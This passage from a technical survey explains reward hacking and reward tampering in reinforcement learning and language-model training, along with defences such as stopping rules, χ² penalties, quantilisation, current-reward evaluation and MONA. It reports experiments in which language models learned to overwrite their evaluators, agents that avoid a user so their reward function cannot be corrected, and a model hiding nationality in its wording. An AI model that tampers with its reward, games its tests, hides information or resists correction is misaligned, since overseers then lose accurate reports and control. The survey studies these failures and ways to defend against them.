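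This rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as the intended reward, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The intended reward rose and then fell. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the decline was less pronounced when the imitation was larger or had more training data.

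### When the intended reward turns only once

A designer who knew that the intended reward had a single peak could increase the optimisation step by step and stop when the intended reward first declined. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for a single peak when a method selects among a model's outputs without training it. The simplest such method is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest observed reward.

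Their theorem replaces each output's observed reward with its percentile u among the reference policy's outputs, from 0 to 1. Stronger selection must then favour higher percentiles, meaning that two quantities rise with u: the ratio of an output's probability under stronger selection to its probability under weaker selection, and the rate at which its log-probability changes as selection strengthens. Best-of-n meets both conditions because its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Under these conditions, the average intended reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection strengthens.

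For example, suppose an output at percentile u has an intended reward of u if u ≤ 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The average intended reward under best-of-n is then n/(n+1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.52 at n = 10 and 0.07 at n = 50. The average percentile keeps rising with n and reaches 0.98 at n = 50.

The published theorem covers any bounded, non-negative intended reward, which is too broad. Suppose the intended reward is 10 between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed reward, 1 between percentiles 98.5 and 99.5, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the average intended reward rises from 1.01 to 1.02 at n = 2, falls to 0.11 at n = 11, climbs to 0.39 near n = 110 and then falls towards 0, so it changes direction three times. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if the intended reward has only one peak as a function of the observed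 reward. Stopping at the first decline is safe only with some assumption of this kind.

The exact optimum under a KL penalty also fits the framework, since it multiplies each output's probability by exp(r̃/β). In the robot's table, the intended reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0 as the observed reward increases, and the intended return changes direction once as β decreases. The result does not apply to the course of a training run, which may not pass through these optima.

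Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of outputs with both observed and intended scores. The designer therefore needs the intended reward for a one-off calibration, for instance from a judge too expensive to use throughout. In one test, the two rewards disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores, earned about 10% more intended reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In another test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one. Some of the small models were misleading from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

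### Why the return turns at a boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. The possible visit distributions form a region with flat sides. Expected return is linear in the visit distribution, so each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the observed and intended rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, following the observed one from the interior raises both returns. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side. The new direction still raises the observed return but may lower the intended one.

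Suppose a robot can clean the whole room, clean only the half that its camera sees, or stay idle. The intended rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the observed rewards are 0.8, 0.9 and 0. The changes in action probabilities that raise the intended and observed returns fastest point in directions about 28 degrees apart. If the robot starts with equal probabilities and follows the observed direction, it stays idle less often, and the intended return rises from 0.43 to 0.64. Once it never stays idle, it can raise the observed return only by replacing full cleans with half cleans. The observed return then rises from 0.85 to 0.90, while the intended return falls to 0.50.

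The same picture gives a stopping rule. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards' directions, and let φ be the angle between the next step and the observed reward's direction. The step makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the intended reward's direction, so it must raise the intended return if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ, because the observed return rises by L·cos φ per unit of distance moved, where L is its steepest possible rate of increase. The rule is therefore to stop when

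rise in observed return / distance moved < L · sin θ

In the example, L is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.32. The rise per unit of distance drops from 0.70 to 0.07 at the boundary, so the rule stops the robot there, where the intended return is highest. This rate never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so no later step would pass the test either.

The rule also stops some training that would have helped. If the observed rewards were 0.9 for a full clean and 0.8 for a half clean, training past the boundary would lead the robot to clean the whole room every time and earn 0.8. The rule still stops it at 0.66, because θ is the same and a designer who knows only θ cannot tell the two cases apart.

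Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards, using small grids, random environments and decision trees. Without the rule, the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these declines, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close.

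The guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expert judgements. The rule also needs visit distributions, which take a lot of resources to estimate in large tasks.

### Hacking relative to a reference policy

The angle between two reward functions gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that no sensible policy would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead requires the observed reward to have a positive correlation ρ with the intended reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the observed reward earns less intended return than the reference policy. This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every imperfect reward is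 hackable.

Under the robot's reference policy from the start of this section, the correlation between the observed and true rewards is 0.80. The camera's reading is misleading only in the 1% of episodes in which the robot covers it. The reward is still hackable, because the policy with the highest observed return always covers the camera and has a true return of 0 instead of 0.64.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much intended return a new policy can lose. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results z̃ and z*. The observed reward then splits into two parts:

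z̃ = ρ·z* + e

The remainder e has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with z*. Let G̃ and G* be the new policy's average values of z̃ and z*. These are its gains over the reference policy in observed and intended reward per step, in standard deviations. Averaging the equation under the new policy gives

G̃ = ρ·G* + (average of e under the new policy)

The last term is the part of the observed gain that may be worthless. Let d₀ and d be the visit distributions of the reference policy and the new one. Since e averages zero under d₀, its average under d is Σ (d − d₀)·e. Multiplying and dividing each term by √d₀ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to √((1−ρ²)·χ²), where

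χ² = Σ (d − d₀)² / d₀

is the χ² divergence between the two visit distributions. Rearranging gives the bound:

G* ≥ ( G̃ − √((1−ρ²)·χ²) ) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, the bound becomes G* ≥ 1.25·G̃ − 0.75·√χ². The intended return is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's whenever the observed gain is at least 0.6·√χ². The table applies the bound to three policies for the robot.

| Policy | G̃ | √χ² | Lower bound on G* | Actual G* |
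|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a full clean | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 95.8% full cleans, 4.2% camera covered | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Always cover the camera | 2.26 | 9.95 | −4.6 | −4.0 |

Covering the camera gives the largest observed gain, but it moves the robot so far from the reference policy that the bound allows a large loss. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the observed return minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a weight derived from ρ. This gives the second policy in the table, which has an intended return of 0.77, while no weight on a KL penalty gives more than 0.72 in this example. The policy still covers the camera about four times as often as the reference policy, because the guarantee covers only the total intended return.

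The bound applies only to policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. It prevents hacking but doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which another policy is better than the reference policy under both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. The designer also has to know ρ, and measuring it requires some access to the intended reward.

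### How the KL penalty differs

Both penalties depend on how much more often the new policy takes an action than the reference policy did. For an action that has become 100 times as common, the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, while χ² uses roughly the ratio itself. The KL penalty is therefore weaker for actions that the reference policy almost never takes, where the correlation is least informative about the observed reward.

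Developers also usually apply the KL penalty to action probabilities rather than to visits. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response, but they differ in longer tasks, where small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties based on action probabilities, including the KL penalty, cannot guarantee that the intended return stays above the reference policy's.

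They compared the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, the observed reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the policy blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which let the other cars drive faster. The table gives the median intended reward over five seeds, and higher is better.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
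| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (not run) |
| Small grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. Penalising visits instead of action probabilities made a large difference for blood glucose, but for the language model the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between seeds. These results use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest intended reward, and a designer normally could not choose the weight this way. Penalising visits is harder to implement because a second network has to estimate the ratio d/d₀ during training.

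### Heavy-tailed errors

The observed reward can be written as the intended reward plus an error. Whether a KL penalty can control that error depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme values of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Such a distribution can still have finite variance.

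Suppose the observed reward averages 0 under the reference policy, and P(t) is the probability that it exceeds t. A new policy raises that probability to c/t and scales down everything else. Since each of these outputs earns more than t, the average observed reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) )

With c = 10, this gives:

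| P(t) | t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 in observed reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by producing more extreme outputs more rarely. The same construction works for any gain c, so the penalised objective has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the intended reward has a light tail, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. The policy then has a very high observed return but no improvement in intended return, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

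A χ² penalty prevents this as long as the observed reward has finite variance. In the heavy-tailed case above, √χ² is about 316 at t = 1,000 and 10,000 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty is larger for more extreme outputs.

A KL penalty is enough when the error is light-tailed and independent of the intended reward. Suppose the error and the intended reward are both normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference policy. The best penalised policy then raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of any gain in observed reward is a gain in intended reward, however weak the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the intended reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if it has no upper bound and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other.

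Requiring the error to be independent of the intended reward is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the intended reward is normally distributed, and the observed reward equals it except when the intended reward is between −1 and 1, where a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 is added. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of intended reward. Yet nearly all outputs with extremely high observed reward have an intended reward between −1 and 1, so selecting them cannot raise the average intended reward above about 1.

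To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in about 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses. The search found no exploit with a small KL divergence, but it covered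 a tiny part of the possible sequences, so one may still exist.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the declines probably happen because errors depend on quality, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. They add that even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the policies in their proof. They also say that bounding the reward rules out those policies, although clipping the reward can distort the goal.

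### Optimising against every sufficiently correlated reward

The correlation allows a stronger bound than Laidlaw and colleagues'. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible intended reward that has correlation ρ with the observed reward under the reference policy. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across these rewards.

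Their formula follows from splitting the intended reward instead of the observed one:

z* = ρ·z̃ + √(1−ρ²)·w

Here w has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z̃. An adversary who picks the intended reward can choose only w. The change from d₀ to d has a total squared size of χ², but G̃² of that lies in the direction of the observed reward, where w has no effect. The adversary can use only the rest, so the worst case is

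G* ≥ ρ·G̃ − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ² − G̃²)

For a robot that always does a full clean, this guarantees a gain of 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the earlier bound. The policy with the best guarantee does full cleans 96.7% of the time and covers the camera 3.3% of the time. Its guaranteed and actual gains are both 0.80, which gives an intended return of 0.77. It still covers the camera more often than the reference policy because a correlation of 0.8 is also consistent with a second intended reward, under which covering the camera is the best action. Ruling out that reward requires information beyond the correlation.

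Some of that information may be available in advance. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. This shrinks the set of possible rewards, and the weights of the worst-case reward show which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

Across five environments, they report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as well as higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations. Their method needs a value for ρ, and its robustness depends on accurate estimates of d/d₀. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad where the reference policy never goes, so a robust policy has to avoid those regions even if the best behaviour lies there.

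### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Penalties and stopping rules leave the faulty reward in place, so they also limit how far the policy can improve. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward instead. They keep the designer's original reward and learn a correction g to add to it. Each round has three steps:

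1. Train a policy on the current reward, r̃ + g.
2. Ask a rater to compare episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

Training on the current reward reveals how it can be exploited, so the comparisons concentrate on behaviour that matters. In the robot example, the first round produces episodes with a covered camera, and the rater usually prefers the reference policy's cleaning. Correcting the reward for one action is then enough, whereas learning a reward from scratch would also require comparisons between full and half cleans.

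A comparison alone doesn't determine which reward to change. Raising the reward for a full clean above 1 would fit the rater's choice as well as lowering the reward for a covered camera below 0.8. But a covered camera would still earn more than a half clean, so a robot that could not finish the room would still cover its camera. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the reward for the episode that the rater preferred, which favours lowering the reward for the other episode. They also penalise any change to the rewards for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was too low somewhere rather than too high.

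For small tasks in which the intended return is linear in known features, a version of the method with extra exploration has a proven regret bound. Its cumulative regret, measured by the intended reward, matches that of an earlier method that learns from comparisons alone, up to constants. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, which none of the penalties above guarantees. The evidence that starting from the designer's reward saves comparisons comes from experiments, not the theorem. On tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

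The repair requires a new round of policy training after each batch of comparisons and a rater who can judge whole episodes. In the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the intended reward, with random mistakes that followed the Bradley–Terry model. A human rater who saw only the camera's readings would prefer the episodes in which the robot covered the camera, and the repair would then preserve the error.

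## When the policy can affect its own reward channel

A rater who sees only the camera's readings misjudges the robot because the robot controls those readings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study this kind of failure in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The learner changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. That process includes the program that computes the reward, the sensors that feed it, and any procedure people use to correct it.

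Reward tampering interferes with the process that produces the reward, rather than exploiting a fixed fault in it. Suppose a program rewards a cleaning robot based on camera readings, and the camera mistakes a shiny floor for a clean one. If the robot polishes a dirty floor, it exploits this fault, but the camera and the program still work as before. If it hangs a picture of a clean room in front of the lens, it breaks the link between the room and the reading, which is called input tampering. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so whether this counts as tampering depends on what the designer meant the reading to track. In reward-function tampering, the robot rewrites the program, for example so that every reading earns 1.

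The distinction does not affect the convergence theorems, as long as the state includes the condition of the camera and the program. It matters to the designer because tampering can also falsify later rewards and the evidence needed to correct them.

### States that always misreport

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model both kinds of failure with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward r*(s) and an observed reward r̃(s), both between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

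r̃(s) = C_s(r*(s))

In most states C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

Their no-free-lunch theorem says that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − r* but the observed rewards are the same. For the robot, treating each action as a state with a fixed reward, the two worlds are:

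| | Full clean | Half clean | Cover camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True reward in the first world | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the mirror world, the owner wants a covered camera, and the reading after a full clean is false. The robot sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its two true returns add up to 1. The best achievable returns are 0.8 and 1, so its two regrets add up to 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Always covering the camera has a regret of 0.8 in the first world, and always doing a full clean has a regret of 0.8 in the mirror world.

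Neither more data nor the robust averages described earlier help, because they only make the estimate of r̃ more precise, and r̃ is the same in both worlds.

The robot needs information from outside its data to rule out the mirror world, however implausible that world is. A limit on the number of corrupt states is not enough to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues consider tasks with at most two corrupt states, in which high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. With 100 states, none of them known to be safe, a learner that maximises observed reward can still lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

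A Bayesian agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can also fail. After exploring, it typically prefers one state. But the same observations are consistent with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward. Only those two states are corrupt in that world, so the limit on corrupt states does not rule it out.

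### Learning a state's reward from elsewhere

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that contradicts a corrupt reward. With decoupled feedback, the agent also receives information about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, a person may evaluate a situation the agent describes, or the agent may learn from a story how good a situation is.

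Suppose that whether a report is false depends on where the agent receives it, and that at most q of these places are corrupt. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it receives reports about that state from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. In the second case, the correct reports all agree and outnumber the false ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. With q = 1, three places are enough, or two if their reports agree, since at least one of the two must be true.

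If every state meets this condition, the agent learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent goes to zero. The time bound is impractical because the proof relies on random exploration. With 25 states, 4 actions and an expected journey of at most 10 steps between any two states, the bound is about 7·10¹⁷ steps.

In the camera example, the robot could ask its owner how good it is to leave the camera covered, once from the hall, once from the kitchen and once while the camera is covered. If the covered camera changes the last answer to a 1, the other two answers are still 0, so the robot takes the majority answer of 0 and goes back to cleaning.

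This works only if the owner looks at the room. An owner who relies on the camera's recordings answers 1 all three times. The reports therefore need to have separate sources of error as well as being delivered in separate places. Everitt and colleagues accept that a supervisor's systematic misjudgements require different assumptions. Decoupled feedback also requires someone to supply reports about every state that matters, which may be expensive.

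### Choosing at random among high-reward states

Quantilisation needs no extra feedback. In its simplest form, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there.

Suppose 1 state in 100 is corrupt, and at least 100(1−δ) states have an observed reward of δ or more, whatever the threshold δ. In the worst case, the corrupt state is on the list and has a true reward of 0, while every other state on the list earns exactly δ. The expected true reward per step is then at least

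δ · (1 − 1/(100(1−δ)))

With δ = 0.5, the list has 50 states and the guarantee is 0.5 · 0.98 = 0.49. With δ = 0.9, it has 10 states and the guarantee is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. With δ = 0.99, the only state on the list may be the corrupt one, so the guarantee is 0. The best threshold is 0.9, which limits the regret to 0.19 per step. In general, with q corrupt states out of n, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n) and the regret is at most

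1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

For two corrupt states in 100, this gives 0.26, compared with the 0.99 that the other two agents can lose.

Quantilisation helps the robot much less, because one of its three options is corrupt. The formula bounds the loss at 0.82, which is more than the robot can lose. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot cleans the whole room or covers the camera with equal probability, and earns 0.4 on average. It would average 0.72 if it had nine equally good ways of cleaning the whole room and one way of covering the camera, but only 0.08 if those numbers were reversed.

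The guarantee thus depends on what counts as a separate option. For longer tasks, Everitt and colleagues choose among policies that draw their rewards from non-overlapping sets of states, so that many routes to one corrupt state do not count as separate options. They call this version impractical because the agent must first evaluate every policy.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.01, and quantilisation with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77. With one goal, quantilisation with the same threshold averaged 0.05. Choosing the goal and the corrupt tile equally often would have averaged about 0.45, so the program apparently did not choose uniformly in that case.

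### Judging plans by the current reward function

Tampering with the reward function can increase an ordinary learner's return because the learner values future rewards as the program installed at that time will compute them. Suppose the robot runs indefinitely, γ is 0.9, and it can spend one step installing a program that always gives 1. Cleaning forever earns 0.8 per step, which is worth 0.8/(1−0.9) = 8. Installing the new program earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9.

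Current-reward evaluation removes this gain. The agent predicts the states a plan leads to and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Even if the robot kept cleaning after installing the new program, the plan would be worth only 0.9 · 8 = 7.2.

Whether the agent resists corrections to its reward function depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has later, it has an incentive to protect the current one, even from its designer. If it plans as though it will always follow the current function, it has no incentive to change or protect that function.

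Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the designer wants diamonds but the program initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The three kinds of agent behave as follows:

- An ordinary learner changes the program to reward both objects and collects both.
- The agent that protects its reward function avoids the user and collects rocks.
- The agent that ignores future changes does not avoid the user, who corrects the program, and it collects diamonds.

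An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function may waste effort carrying rocks to the goal that it later has to remove. It also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

If the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and scores states of the world rather than later versions of itself, the agent gains nothing by changing the program. The result is only about incentives, so the agent could still change the program by accident, and the current reward function could still be wrong.

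The robot would still cover its camera, because the current program gives a reward of 1 for the reading the robot expects to get. Everitt and colleagues suggest preventing such input tampering by applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that remembers covering the camera still believes the room is dirty. Their approach requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal the true state of the room.

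### Short-term optimisation with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with plans in which one step sets up an undeserved reward at a later one. At each step, their agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Under this objective, the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

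One test of MONA used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward of 1, and the episode is supposed to end when the camera sees the first box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so the MONA agent has no incentive to do it unless the overseer approves. When approval was based on a policy that did the task properly, the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but some planning horizons still gave good performance without tampering.

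The guarantee now depends on the overseer. If immediate reward plus approval is within ε of the correct Q-value for every action, the earlier bound for inaccurate Q-values limits the loss to 2ε/(1−γ). MONA's short horizon does not prevent tampering that is rewarded within a single step. A cleaning robot that gets a reading of 1 as soon as it covers the camera will still cover it, unless the overseer recognises the problem and gives that action low enough approval.

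Approval also must not depend on actual outcomes. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its wording. MONA prevented this and scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed model made from the rewritten text, the trained model again conveyed nationality through its wording.

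The drawback is that the agent does not learn even excellent plans if the overseer cannot see their value. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time.

### Models that could overwrite their evaluator

Two recent experiments gave language models access to the material that determined their reward, and measured true performance separately. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems of medium and high difficulty, with five random seeds for each. Both models turned to tampering across the seeds. Their early attempts mostly failed, and from about step 10 they went back to solving the problems. After about step 25 they tampered again and succeeded.

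Gupta and Joshi report that one of the models, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering 99.9% of the time. Without access to the evaluator, it solved 1.2% of test problems, compared with 12.0% for a version whose training penalised signs of tampering in its internal activations.

The models returned to tampering partly because honest reward was scarce. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. This fits the earlier analysis of triggers, in which the incentive to use a trigger grows as the other responses fail more often.

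*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles whose solutions a program could check exactly. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their true performance plateaued. The other six improved at the task.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that earned the observed reward, including the roughly 1.2% that involved tampering. Two of the six models now tampered in 80–90% of responses at the peak, and their true performance collapsed. The other four tampered much less or hardly at all. A small number of examples can thus give a model the coverage it needs to find a way of tampering, though the effect varies greatly between models.

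In both experiments, a model could tamper within a single response, so MONA's short horizon would not have removed the incentive to do so. Wu and Tang note that denying a model write access to its tests is generally simpler than intervening in its internal representations.

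## What a correct reward still leaves open

Suppose that nobody can tamper with the reward and r̃ equals r* for every state and action, so both reward errors in the designer's loss are zero. The agent may still not behave as intended, because the learner may never find the best policy, a reward for single steps may not be able to express the intention, or a policy that earns full reward in training may behave differently afterwards.

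### Two states and one weight

Large tasks rule out the table that the convergence proofs for Q-learning assume. The learner instead computes all its Q-values from a limited number of weights, so each update changes many estimates at once. In linear Q-learning, every state-action pair has a known feature vector x(s,a), and its Q-value is x(s,a)·w, where w is the vector of weights. The update becomes

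w ← w + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of x(s′,a′)·w − x(s,a)·w ] · x(s,a)

Two states and a single weight are enough to make this diverge. Each state has one action. The first state has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and every reward is 0. The correct values are therefore 0, which the learner can represent exactly with w = 0. But an update in the first state gives

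w ← w + η · (0 + γ·2w − w) = w · (1 + η(2γ−1))

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, each such update multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from 1, the weight grows to 1.098, 1.206 and 1.324 over the first three updates, and reaches about 11,500 after 100. Each update raises the first estimate towards its target, but the target is 1.98w, so the target rises by almost twice as much.

An update in the second state multiplies w by 0.6, because the target there is 0. If the learner plays whole episodes, the two updates alternate and each pair multiplies w by about 0.66, so the estimates converge to 0. With small steps, w grows only if fewer than about 20% of the updates come from the second state.

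This failure requires approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. The approximation here is the shared weight. Bootstrapping means the target contains the learner's own estimate, and off-policy data visit states in different proportions from the policy that the learner is evaluating. If the learner instead kept a separate estimate for each state in a table, the second state's estimate would go to 0 after enough visits, however rare, and then the first state's would too. If the target were the observed return of 0 instead of a bootstrapped estimate, each update in the first state would multiply w by 0.9, moving it toward 0. GRPO does not bootstrap, so it cannot diverge in this way.

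The contraction argument fails because the learner has to fit its features to the result of each Bellman update. The Bellman equation changes the estimates 1 and 2 to 1.98 and 0, which reduces the largest error slightly. But no single weight produces both new values. Fitting only the first state gives w = 1.98 and estimates of 1.98 and 3.96, so the largest error nearly doubles.

### Bounded weights are not correct weights

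Baird showed in 1995 that linear Q-learning can diverge, but Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights stay bounded with probability 1 if the learner chooses its actions suitably. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate at which the weights converge to a bounded set.

The learner in both results picks a random action with a small probability. Otherwise, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(κ·Q), where κ is a constant κ₀ divided by the length of w, or just κ₀ if that length is below 1. Without this division, growing weights would make the learner greedier, so it would exploit its own approximation errors and push the weights up further. For example, if κ₀ is 1, w has length 1, and two actions differ in Q-value by 1, the learner picks the higher-valued action 73% of the time. If w becomes ten times as long, the gap grows to 10, and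 the learner would pick that action 99.995% of the time without the division but still 73% with it.

If the share of random actions is small enough, κ₀ is large enough and the step sizes shrink as 1/t, the average squared length of the weights after t updates is eventually at most

B₁ · ‖w₀‖² / (t+t₀)ᶜ + B₂

where w₀ is the starting vector and the other symbols are positive constants. The first term vanishes as t grows, but B₂ does not. For Q-learning with a table, the same paper proves convergence to the optimal Q-values, with no such remainder.

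*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves that the weights themselves approach a ball around zero with probability 1, and bounds how fast they do so. The results assume finitely many states and actions, no redundant features, and an environment in which choosing actions at random can lead from any state to any other.

This rules out infinite weights but does little to constrain behaviour. A ball around zero that contains w also contains −w, which ranks all the actions in the opposite order. The weights may also never settle, because they determine the policy, the policy determines the data, and the data change the weights. Linear SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, can keep moving within such a ball forever, whatever the step sizes.

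Bellman completeness, which exploring with outcome feedback also requires, would close much of this gap. It holds when the learner can represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to any of its candidate functions. The two-state example violates it, even though the learner can represent the correct answer. If completeness holds and the data cover every state and action, a learner that fully refits its weights in each round can, with enough data, reproduce each Bellman update exactly, and the contraction argument works again.

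No comparable result covers ordinary Q-learning with neural networks. Liu and colleagues leave nonlinear approximation to future work. They report that existing analyses of neural Q-learning often assume completeness or a data-gathering policy that is already close to optimal. Neither assumption is easy to check for a real network.

### Intentions that no Markov reward expresses

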